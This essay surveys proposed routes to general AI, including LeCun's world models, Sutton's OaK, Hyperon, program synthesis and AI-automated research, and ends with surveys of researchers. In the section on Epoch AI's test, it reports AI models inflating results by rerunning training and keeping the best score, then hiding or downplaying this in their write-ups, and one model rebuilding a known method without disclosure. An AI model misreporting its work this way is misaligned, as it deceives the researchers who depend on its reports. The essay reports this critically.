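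In an April 2026 interview, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, named continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency as things current AI systems lack, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In February he had also named long-term planning, as Sharma reports in *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*. He told Big Technology, a newsletter, in January that AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs", but that known techniques still had plenty of room to improve. LeCun would add a model of the physical world to the list.

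Nearly everyone lists continual learning among the missing abilities, because a model's parameters stay frozen after its release. A frozen model can still learn within a task if it keeps its notes and reasoning in its context, and recent models have become very good at this. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei et al., 2026) reports a best AI score of about 13% on a preview of ARC-AGI-3, a test that uses unfamiliar games. In September, Astra nearly solved the much larger full version, though it did much worse when it couldn't keep its reasoning between moves. Existing methods have therefore largely closed the gap in cases where the rules a model must learn fit into its notes.

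Lasting skills are harder to add. The obvious method is to keep training the model on its own work, but neural networks that learn one thing after another tend to overwrite what they knew and can also lose the ability to learn. In a 2024 paper in Nature, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta trained a network to tell apart one pair of image categories after another. It got up to 89% right on early pairs but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as good as a simple linear model. Regularly resetting a few of the least-used units kept networks learning, though the networks they tested were far smaller than language models.

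Part of the memory problem is capacity. Several leading models can take in a million tokens at once, or about 750,000 words, which would take a person 60 hours to read at 3.5 words a second. A working year is over thirty times longer, so a model on a year-long project would have to discard or summarize nearly everything it saw. Hassabis prefers a selective memory that stores only what is important, as he says the brain does. Agents already keep notes for this purpose, but no program can score their guesses about what will matter in three months.

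Whether existing methods can supply planning and consistency depends on how reliable the agent has to be. Agents built with these methods have had a 50% chance of completing week-long tasks in METR's tests, but Naam estimates that they are reliable only on far shorter tasks in companies' own work. Hassabis complains that a model can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still make mistakes in elementary maths if the question is worded in a certain way.

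The widest gap appears to be in handling the physical world. *RoboJEPA* (2026) reports that, in tests on a real robot arm, a robot model called π0.5 picked up an object and placed it elsewhere on 53% of attempts but never succeeded at the easier task of lifting one.

Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, gives a much longer list of 23 constraints, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. He concludes that neither scaling nor any single new architecture can satisfy them all. He examines six in depth and calls the rest candidates. His list is meant to include only properties that any general intelligence would need, not just a human one. That is hard to check when people are the only example, and critics have been wrong about such requirements before. In 1950, learning from mistakes looked like the main thing a chess machine lacked, yet Deep Blue beat Kasparov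 mostly by searching.

### LeCun's plan

LeCun told an audience in Paris in September that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). He had already set out his alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He left Meta in late 2025 and now runs AMI Labs, which has $1.03 billion (Tech Times, *Yann LeCun World Models Bet*, 2026).

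The paper begins with the fact that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. LeCun thinks this is possible because the teenager already has a world model, an internal sense of how things behave, and can predict a skid without having to experience one. His agent has six modules:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world from the sensors.
- The world model predicts how that state will change, including in response to the agent's actions.
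- The cost module produces one number for the agent's discomfort. Designers fix part of it in advance, like pain or hunger, and another part, the critic, learns to predict future discomfort.
- The actor proposes a sequence of actions and adjusts it until the world model predicts a low cost. The agent carries out the first action and plans again.
- Short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states along with their costs.
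- The configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand and chooses sub-goals.

LeCun argues that scaling up language models won't be enough, for two reasons. The first is that they assign a probability to every possible next token, which works for words but not for video, where the possible next frames are endless. The second is that they can reason only in very limited ways, and that it is essentially impossible to give them a goal on the fly. The second reason is less convincing now, because people give language models goals in plain words, and the models search for proofs and programs that meet them. Researchers still dispute his point about video.

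### How the world model learns

LeCun's world model avoids predicting pixels. A driver needs to anticipate the other cars but not the position of every leaf on the trees beside the road. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, an encoder turns each observation into a short list of numbers, and a predictor estimates the next list from the current one and the agent's action. Training reduces the error

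|F(z, a) − z′|²

where z is the current list, a the action, z′ the next list and F the predictor.

A model trained by this rule alone can reach zero error without learning anything about the video. Suppose a video shows a ball moving one step to the right in each frame. If the encoder outputs the ball's position (1, 2, 3, 4), the predictor learns to add one, and the error is zero. But an encoder that outputs 0 for every frame also gets zero error. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes existing JEPA methods as highly prone to this failure, called collapse.

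One remedy, VICReg, adds a penalty when a number varies too little across the training examples. If the threshold is a standard deviation of 1, the positions 1 to 4 have a standard deviation of about 1.1 and incur no penalty, while the constant zeros incur a penalty of 1. VICReg also penalizes numbers that duplicate one another. LeCun's full method requires representations that are as informative and predictable as possible. It also allows a small extra input for whatever the model can't predict, such as which way another car will turn.

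LeCun wanted to stack several joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), with higher ones making longer-range predictions in more abstract terms. He only outlined this part, and *VJEPA* (2026) calls it a blueprint that "does not specify a concrete training objective". *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, supplied a training objective in October and trained up to four levels together.

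Their hardest navigation test was a simulated four-legged "ant" in a maze. The top level plans a route to the goal in coarse steps, and its first predicted state becomes the target for the level below, and so on down to the bottom level, which moves the legs. The ant reached its goal 18% of the time with one level, 39% with two, 73% with three and 63% with four. The higher levels kept information about the ant's position but lost information about its legs. This useful loss of detail appeared only in environments where some things changed at least twice as fast as others, and not in the block-pushing or cube-lifting tasks.

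Compute was not the constraint for these planners, which had a budget of 10¹⁴ FLOP per attempt, about a tenth of a second's work for a current AI chip. Long time spans are a bigger worry, because each level's steps cover only twice as much time as those of the level below. If a bottom-level step lasts a tenth of a second, a step that covers a year would need about 28 more levels. A larger ratio between levels would reduce that number, but the ant already did worse with four levels than with three.

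The team also found a gap in the 2022 recipe. When they trained on videos of real robots, in which every clip shows a different room, planning failed completely. The encoder could record which room a clip showed and ignore the robot, because the room is perfectly predictable within a clip but varies enough between clips to pass the variation check. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by also training the model to work out, from two consecutive lists, which action the robot had taken. This was an ordinary research problem, but more computing power would not have solved it. They scored the improved model's plans against recordings, so it has not yet controlled a physical robot.

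### Results on robots

Other versions have controlled robots. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model that learned mostly from internet video and then from a small amount of robot footage. It used robot arms in two laboratories to pick up and move objects without any training there. Planning each action took about 16 seconds with abstract predictions and roughly 4 minutes with pixel predictions, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models.

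*Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports better planning from a model that represents a scene as a set of objects instead of a grid of image patches. On 108 planning problems for a robot arm, the model succeeded 86.1% of the time, against 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of the 2025 model. On the 30 problems that involved placing an object, Slot-JEPA succeeded on 23 and V-JEPA 2.1 on none.

Success also generally rises with model size in *RoboJEPA*, which compares several sizes of one model on grasping, lifting and placing. Similar evidence made scaling persuasive for language models, but these are three short tasks, and the researchers showed the robot its goal by placing the object by hand and photographing it.

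LeCun's approach also has competitors. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) describes a world model that predicts changes in an internal representation but then reconstructs the video, so that people can check its predictions against what happens. Researchers therefore have not settled whether a world model should generate images.

### The configurator

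LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of his proposal. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a forum post, criticizes it as a pointer to "all the component interactions LeCun doesn't want to think about".

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) uses a robot that makes crêpes to explain planning at several levels. For such a robot, the configurator would have to turn the request into sub-goals, such as having the ingredients on the table and the batter mixed. It would have to give each sub-goal a cost that is low only when the robot has achieved it, and make the perception module attend to the batter and ignore irrelevant objects. LeCun suggests mechanisms for adjusting the other modules, such as feeding extra tokens into a transformer, but he leaves open how the configurator would learn to choose the sub-goals.

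A team building LeCun's design would have to invent a way for the system to choose its own sub-goals. People could write the sub-goals by hand, as V-JEPA 2's experimenters did when they gave the robot three in a row, but then people would be doing that part of the planning. LeCun wanted every module to be differentiable, so that an error in the final result could be used to correct earlier choices. He concedes that this may fail for discrete choices, such as whether to fetch the eggs before heating the pan. Trial and error would work eventually, but his design was meant to avoid huge numbers of trials.

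More computing power can speed up the search for a plan, but somebody must first supply the difficult parts, which are a list of possible sub-goals, a world model that stays accurate for the whole recipe and an objective function that scores the crêpe correctly. Suppose the list has 20 sub-goals and a task takes ten of them in order. That makes 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, sequences. If the robot needed 16 seconds to evaluate each one, checking them all would take around five million years. Given the same inputs, a computer a trillion times faster would finish in under three minutes.

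Zhang and colleagues have built part of the configurator's job into their system, whose upper levels generate sub-goals for the lower ones. A person still supplies the final goal as an image, and nothing adjusts perception or the cost function to suit the task. Ordinary language models can list the steps for making crêpes, so one could perhaps serve as the configurator. That would be a different design from LeCun's, and it would require connecting the language model's sentences to the world model's numerical representations, which Zhang and colleagues list as future work.

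A proposal to reach AGI with teams of specialized agents has a similar gap. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that one model trained on everything learns far less efficiently than specialists do. In their formula, halving a learner's error takes 2^D times as much data, where D measures the complexity of what it has to learn. That is about a million times as much data at D = 20, and 32 times as much if a router can split the work into pieces with D = 5. But the derivation assumes that the tasks divide cleanly and that the router makes almost no mistakes. It also assumes that the single model can't discover the tasks' structure for itself, which large networks seem to do fairly well.

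### Sutton's agent that never stops learning

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks an agent should learn from its own experience rather than from what people have written. In 2022 he, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski published the Alberta Plan, a twelve-step research programme for the following five to ten years. It begins with simple predictors that keep learning indefinitely, moves on to planning, and reaches prototypes of a complete agent only in the later steps. The next-to-last prototype is called Oak, short for "options and knowledge", and Sutton described a fuller version, OaK, in a lecture in August 2025.

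An option is a way of behaving plus a condition for stopping, such as "drive until you reach the charger". OaK would build its own options in a cycle, which is easiest to follow with a robot vacuum cleaner:

1. The agent constructs a feature from its sensor data, such as "I am on the charger".
2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature true.
3. It learns an option that does so.
4. It learns a model of the option's results: from the kitchen, this takes 40 seconds and uses 2% of the battery.
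5. It plans with the model, treating the whole trip as a single step.

The agent can then build new features out of the old ones and repeat the cycle, so that it can plan further ahead. Every part keeps learning, and each adjustable number has its own learning speed, which the agent also learns.

The middle of the cycle is fairly well developed, because researchers have worked on options since the 1990s and have demonstrated the steps in small simulated worlds. Sutton acknowledges that the rest has unsolved problems. Every part of the design needs reliable continual learning in deep networks, which it doesn't yet have, as his group's image experiment showed. Nobody knows a good general way to construct new features either. An agent with 1,000 sensor signals could combine them in about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. A faster computer can try more of these combinations, but the agent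 may only find out whether a feature is useful much later, after it has built plans on it.

Like AIXI, OaK needs a reward. An agent that learns mostly from its own experience may learn slowly, since it would have to discover for itself many things that a language model gets from text. Sutton would presumably reply that what people write is a poor substitute for finding out what works. Language model developers have moved some way toward his view by adding a lot of reinforcement learning, but their models still stop learning before release.

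### Goertzel's OpenCog and Hyperon

Goertzel has described his design as underfunded more consistently than LeCun or Sutton have described theirs. In the mid-2000s he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)". He founded OpenCog, an open-source project, in 2008, and in 2014 he and two co-authors published the design in two volumes, *Engineering General Intelligence*.

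OpenCog stores facts, goals and procedures in one large network, and several algorithms work on it at once. One reasons with probabilistic logic, another evolves small programs, and a third, the attention system, divides up processing time roughly as a market would. The design depends on the algorithms helping each other when one gets stuck, which Goertzel calls cognitive synergy. For example, the reasoning algorithm faces far too many possible next steps, and the attention system is supposed to direct it to the few that matter.

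The individual algorithms exist and are useful. The team built virtual dogs that learned tricks by imitation, and used the program-evolving part to analyse genetic data. But nobody has shown that the synergy grows strong enough to produce general ability. The books give reasons to expect that it will, but no way to predict how strong it will be.

SingularityNET, a company Goertzel co-founded, raised $36 million in about a minute by selling digital tokens in 2017. That was a lot for the project but little next to the budgets of the largest laboratories, so the claim about funding has never been fully tested. Goertzel's group rebuilt the foundations as OpenCog Hyperon, with a new programming language called MeTTa, because the old system was hard to use and to scale. A team with a finished design would have spent the money on running it at a larger scale. The group released an early version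 of Hyperon in 2024. Hyperon can also include neural networks, such as language models, as components, so the design has changed in substance since Goertzel first described it as ready to build.

### Program synthesis and ARC-AGI

François Chollet created the first ARC test in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that links them and apply it to a new grid. Chollet favours program synthesis, in which the computer searches for a short program that turns every example input into its output, then runs that program on the new grid. In 2025 he and Mike Knoop started a company, Ndea, to pursue this approach.

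Searching for a program is difficult because 100 basic operations can form 10²⁰ programs of ten steps. If a neural network can narrow the choice to five promising operations at each step, fewer than 10 million programs remain. Chollet proposes combining the network's guesses with an exact search and saving useful pieces of program in a library for later puzzles.

Results on ARC-AGI are good but hard to credit to one method. Vahdati and colleagues reviewed 82 approaches and found that program synthesis, neural networks and mixtures all scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. They took this as a sign of a fundamental weakness in combining rules. But their own figures were already evidence against this, since Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, where the average person who takes the test scores 60%. Astra later nearly solved ARC-AGI-3. Most of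 these gains came from general-purpose language models that reason at length, though some systems had such a model write and revise programs, which is roughly what Chollet recommends.

His point about efficiency has held up better. One system with 7 million parameters, far smaller than a language model, solved 45% of the first version's puzzles by training on the puzzles themselves. But program synthesis is a complete design for AGI only where someone can supply examples and check the answers exactly, and nobody has said what those examples would be for a task like managing a hospital.

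### Seventy-two projects

In 2020, McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute counted 72 active AGI projects in 37 countries. The projects had no common architecture. Baum's 2017 list included DeepMind and OpenAI alongside Cyc's hand-entered rules, the Blue Brain simulation, AIXI and Goertzel's design.

Groups trying to break RSA with quantum computers disagree about whether to use atoms or superconducting circuits, but they all intend to run Shor's algorithm. If one of the 72 AGI projects had held a comparable design, we might expect the others to have adopted it and competed for chips. Something like that has since happened with language models because of their results, though there is no theory of how large a model would have to be for general intelligence. The researchers with the most prominent alternatives still disagree with one another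 about fundamentals, such as whether an agent should learn mainly by watching or by acting.

### Whether neural networks can suffice in principle

Some critics argue that no neural network, however large, could be generally intelligent. If they are right, no design based on neural networks lacks only computing power. In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) calls neural networks "static function approximators" and argues that a trained network is a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs, while intelligence requires a structure that can reorganize itself. The universal approximation theorem proves that a big enough network can closely match any continuous function, but in his view it doesn't address this structural problem.

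He is right about the theorem, which doesn't show that training will find the right parameters.

The argument fails because a fixed network need not have fixed behaviour. A laptop's circuits don't change, but it can run a program that rewrites itself because the program and its data are in memory. A network in a loop can use memory in the same way. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a network that feeds its output back into itself can carry out any computation, if its numbers can be arbitrarily precise. Real networks have limited precision and memory, but so do laptops and brains. Similarly, Astra learned the games in ARC-AGI-3 with frozen parameters.

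Developers also choose to freeze a language model's parameters after training, because continued training causes forgetting and is hard to control. These are problems with the training method rather than limits on what a network can be.

Bui also draws on John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The man's answers are perfect, but Searle argues that he doesn't understand Chinese. Definitions of AGI concern what a system can do, so a machine could meet them without understanding anything.

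The weaker version of the claim, that today's training methods won't find the right parameters at any affordable scale, is harder to dismiss. It is empirical, and so far each larger generation of models has been some evidence against it.

### The five tests

| Test | LeCun | Sutton's OaK | Hyperon | Program synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified? | World model mostly; configurator and cost no | Options yes; features and continual learning no | Components yes; their cooperation no | For puzzles with exact answers |
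| Reason to expect general intelligence? | Analogy with how animals learn | Analogy with how animals learn | Argument that the parts will help one another | Skill at learning new puzzles |
| Compute requirement stated? | No | No | No | Only for particular searches |
| Do smaller versions improve as predicted? | Yes, on short robot tasks | Separate pieces work in small worlds | No clear trend | Yes, on ARC |
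| What else is missing? | How to choose sub-goals | How to invent features and keep learning | Evidence of synergy | A way to pose open-ended tasks |

The compute figures are missing because parts of the designs are missing. Cotra could estimate the compute for a training run because she assumed that an existing method would work. The configurator has no algorithm, so nobody can count its operations.

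LeCun's plan has the strongest case for progress, because his colleagues have turned one of its outlines into working code and larger versions of the world model perform better. But progress so far has also come from new training rules and better representations, and the tasks take seconds or minutes. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) described earlier planning results as "promising yet still limited".

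AMI Labs could afford a large training run if it had a finished design. According to *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, a summary of a TechCrunch report in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, co-founder Michael Rabbat says the company is still researching and building, and he gave no product plans or timetable.

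## Using AI to find the missing design

The alternatives to language models lack algorithms, but computers can run programs that search for the missing algorithms. If AI systems can do AI research, a company without a design for AGI needs only enough computing power to search for one. Several of the largest AI companies are now betting on this.

### How the loop would work

The search would go in a cycle:

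1. An AI agent studies the code that trains a model and proposes a change, such as a new rule for adjusting the parameters.
2. It writes the code and trains two small models, one with the change and one without.
3. It compares their scores on a set of problems, keeps the change if it helped, and tries another.
4. The developers use the best changes in their next full-size training run.
5. The new model takes over the agent's job and, being more capable, finds better changes.

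Parts of this already work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) mention several cases in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed score, for instance by optimizing the training of a small language model. METR's study at Anthropic attributed most of the company's faster progress to AI's help with research, which suggests that people and AI together are already going through the whole cycle. But Genewein and colleagues say that the automation of AI research "has only just begun".

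Whether the loop would speed up depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Suppose research speed takes a year to double the first time. If ideas stay equally hard to find, the next doubling takes six months and the one after that three, so mathematically, speed becomes infinite after two years. If each doubling makes the next ideas twice as hard to find, the effects cancel and every doubling takes a year. If it makes them three times as hard, each doubling takes longer than the last. Genewein and colleagues call the accelerating case hyperbolic growth and note that in natural systems, frictions usually stop it long before it becomes infinite. Nobody knows when frictions would stop it in AI research.

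### Running experiments and choosing them

Choosing which experiments to run takes judgement, but a company can partly make up for poor judgement by using more computing power to run more experiments. Suppose only one in a thousand of an AI agent's ideas for a better training method works. If it tries 2,300 ideas, the chance that at least one works is about 90%. At 3,000 chip-hours per idea and $2 an hour, that costs about $14 million, compared with roughly half a billion dollars for the largest training runs. If better judgement raised the odds to one in twenty, 45 tries would give the same chance.

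The agent also has to recognise which ideas work. Scores vary by chance, and if a useless idea passes the test 5% of the time, about 115 of the 2,300 will pass alongside two or three good ones. More computing power can fix this, because testing those that pass twice more leaves less than one false success on average. A bigger problem is that some changes only help large models. A test at 1% of the size of GPT-6 Astra's training run would occupy 100,000 chips for 28 hours, so a company using that many chips all year could test only about 300 ideas.

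This assumes that the test measures the right thing. An agent can easily find out whether a change raises scores on maths problems, but nobody has a quick test for whether a change would help a model learn a job over a year or choose worthwhile research. Today's models seem weakest in these areas.

So it matters a lot how much of AI research consists of raising a known score. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from February 2026, assumes that much of it does. The work includes finding optimizations in complex software and testing changes to training, and much of that comes down to software engineering. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at the leading companies depends on open-ended research.

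### The companies' targets

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced internal goals of building an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the same year that an automated researcher was a few years away. According to The Decoder, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that full self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help, hadn't happened but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

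OpenAI's September date has passed, and whether the company met its goal is partly a matter of judgment, because "intern" isn't a precise standard. OpenAI reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the later training stages of a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt, saving its researchers weeks of work. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts Sol below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which is roughly the point where a model is worth as much to each researcher as a good mid-career engineer, though an intern isn't expected to be that useful. In October, OpenAI's agents finished about a third of the real research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That might not be good enough for a human intern, but an agent that works overnight and costs very little is still useful at that success rate. OpenAI seems to have met the goal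 in a weak sense. The 2028 goal is much harder, because a researcher also has to choose the problems.

Anthropic says people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its research. This figure is hard to interpret because the head of a human laboratory also makes very few of its decisions, and one choice about what to build may matter more than hundreds about how to build it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should rethink long timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. Anthropic may already be past that threshold by number of decisions, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it is past it when decisions are weighted by importance.

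### Two tests on unpublished research

Epoch AI tried to measure invention directly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which models had to come up with a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which people had recently published. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program that fails its tests just counts as a failure. SDPO also shows the model the feedback, such as an error message, and works out how the model would have written the program with that information. It then trains the model to write that way without the feedback, so the model learns much more from each mistake.

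GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Epoch AI gave each of them 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to improve on, and cut off their internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, and counting only the improvements that Epoch AI accepted as legitimate, Sol achieved 15%. Even that seems to have come from older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

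Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best result. If a useless method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The transcripts show that both models recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up left them out. This undermines the plan of running thousands of agents at once, since a person would have to check every claimed success.

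GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study. Both showed signs of having memorised SDPO, so their results can't show whether they could have invented it. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several bad experiments. Neither matched the original paper's results. Fable 5 didn't either, even when Epoch AI gave it the text, so a model can have the right idea and still fail to make it work.

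SDPO was a high standard, though, because it is an idea that worked, and the comparison leaves out everyone who tried something else and failed. One human team with 3,000 GPU-hours might well have done no better than Sol. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better than models would have a year ago.

Kirgis and colleagues studied research that has no fixed score to improve. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, before either paper was public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built for. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the two original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference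 submission.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering well enough: they reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the agents showed poor judgement. The one working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after 5. Both agents began with their most ambitious idea, tested it on small or artificial datasets, dropped it too soon and ended up with the weakest option. One grader objected that one agent had tried a few unsuccessful signals and concluded that no such signal could work.

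Neither agent spent even half of its budget for model use, so a larger one would hardly have helped.

The agents could also ask AI reviewers for criticism. Over as many as fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewer built into the setup never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both papers were bad, so the rejections don't show that the reviewer can tell good research from bad. If AI reviewers can do this, developers could train agents to satisfy them, and the gap in judgement might close quickly.

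Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. FrontierML, a broader test from November, supports the same conclusion. It gives agents 12 hours and access to GPUs for each of 25 machine-learning research challenges, and they must develop their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell below the target, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026).

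### The Riemann hypothesis

AI did far better in mathematics. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, argued that computing power grows fairly predictably but that AI probably needs fundamental mathematical insights, which are hard to predict. He retold a story about the mathematician David Hilbert, who said in the early 1920s that probably everyone present would see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and nobody would see a proof that 2 to the power √2 is transcendental (not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients). The proof about 2 to the power √2 came within a few years, and Fermat's last theorem was proved in 1994. The Riemann hypothesis was still unsolved when Muehlhauser wrote.

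The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of a function Bernhard Riemann linked to the prime numbers, except some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic asked an internal version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem. Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work, with 60 other agents vetting them, and didn't find a proof. It did raise the known minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard saw no pathway either, and Scientific American explained that even 100% would leave room for rare exceptions.

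On October 6, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude for about six weeks and released a proof of the full hypothesis on November 20. According to his letter, which Zvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge decided to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and found a comparable situation in the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that he doesn't yet understand all of the argument.

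Here, compute seems to have produced insight under a person's direction. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that in March the mathematician Terence Tao said people prize such problems partly because they are "pretty sure" that a solution needs new mathematics or a new connection between fields. Claude supplied a lot of what Tao described in weeks.

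Muehlhauser was still right that it is hard to predict when insights will come. In July, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and a week before it came they expected it in 2035. About a month before the proof, Tao suggested "maybe 2050". Claude itself put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05%. The proof came sooner than all of these forecasts suggested, so anyone who expects insight to take decades because it usually has should probably shorten the estimate.

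### From proofs to AI research

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the proof should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. *Understanding AI* expresses more doubt, suggesting that a model could solve the hardest maths problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Alpöge's proof had an unusually good test. He released it as 17 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean, and volunteers certified it the next day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people compiled the code, two programs confirmed that its theorem was the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Nobody had to understand the argument to check it. AI research has no comparable test. An experiment gives a noisy score after hours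 or days, and the score may not measure what the researchers care about.

Still, mathematics is a harder case than the checker makes it look. Lean can confirm a finished step, but not whether a line of attack is worth another week, which Claude had to judge many times. So a model can develop some research judgement when only the final result is checkable. The same might work in AI research when the final result is a clear measurement, such as the number of operations needed to train a model to a given standard.

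Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), who worked on the study with Kirgis, largely accept this in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They expect rapid progress on efficiency and other goals that a computer can verify, but doubt that it will lead to broad self-improvement. They also point to Amdahl's law, under which the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If AI makes half of the work a hundred times faster, the whole project goes only about twice as fast. If it speeds up 90% of the work that much, the project goes about nine times as fast.

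Some sceptics go further and argue that current systems can improve their own kind of AI but can't invent its successor. Anthropic's description of Claude partly fits this view, since it says Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts. The usual reply is that each generation only has to make the next one a little better, and most past gains in algorithms came from many small changes. The Riemann proof also makes it harder to argue that current systems can never find a deep idea, because Tao had said a month earlier that the hypothesis needed something beyond current AI.

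But that reply holds only if agents can reliably find modest ideas, and Epoch AI tested whether they can. SDPO is a clever improvement to reinforcement learning, not a new paradigm, and Sol and Fable 5 didn't find anything close to it. For now, this failure seems a more serious problem for the loop than the question of paradigm shifts.

### The five tests

Anyone with access to a good model can specify the loop and start running it today, but the loop is a plan for finding a design, so the design it would produce is not yet specified.

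Human researchers have made AI steadily more general by this same cycle of proposing and testing, so enough agents as good as those researchers should be able to continue to general intelligence. The argument is a little circular, because an agent with all of a good researcher's abilities, including judgement, would already be close to AGI. It avoids this circularity only if AI research needs a narrower set of skills than most paid work does. Kirgis and colleagues' results are evidence against that, since the agents failed on the less mechanical parts of the job.

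Nobody has stated a compute requirement either. The $14 million search above depends on an invented success rate of one in a thousand. For an idea that nobody has had yet, the rate for today's agents could be one in a billion or zero.

Smaller versions of the loop have improved in that newer models complete more of the research tasks people give them. No one has measured a similar trend in how well models choose research questions, and the evidence on that so far comes from a handful of projects. Besides compute, the loop lacks agents that report failed experiments honestly and a trustworthy measure of general ability for them to aim at.

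## How AI researchers judge the gap

Most AI researchers surveyed on the question doubt that more computing power alone would produce AGI. They agree much less about what is missing and have a poor record of predicting when somebody will find it. The heads of the largest AI companies mostly sound more confident, and some expect AGI within a few years.

### Surveys on whether scaling is enough

The most quoted figure comes from a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. In its survey, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 people who answered the survey, about two thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% did corporate research. A fifth of all respondents were students.

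AAAI let respondents choose which topics to answer questions about. A little over 55% (about 260 people) answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% (about 150) answered those on robots and other embodied AI. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% figure comes from a few hundred people who chose the subject and probably have stronger views on it than their colleagues do.

Three years earlier, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced language models. Only 17% of the 327 respondents agreed, even weakly, that scaling up existing techniques with the compute and data that could exist this century would be enough to "practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP". On average, respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree,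 which was the widest gap between guess and result of any question in the survey.

So people in the field thought belief in scaling was nearly three times as common as it was. Michael and colleagues suspect that public discussion of the big models gave a false impression. The sampling error on the 17% is about four points, too small to explain the gap. Only 5% of those eligible responded, though, and 37% of the respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter.

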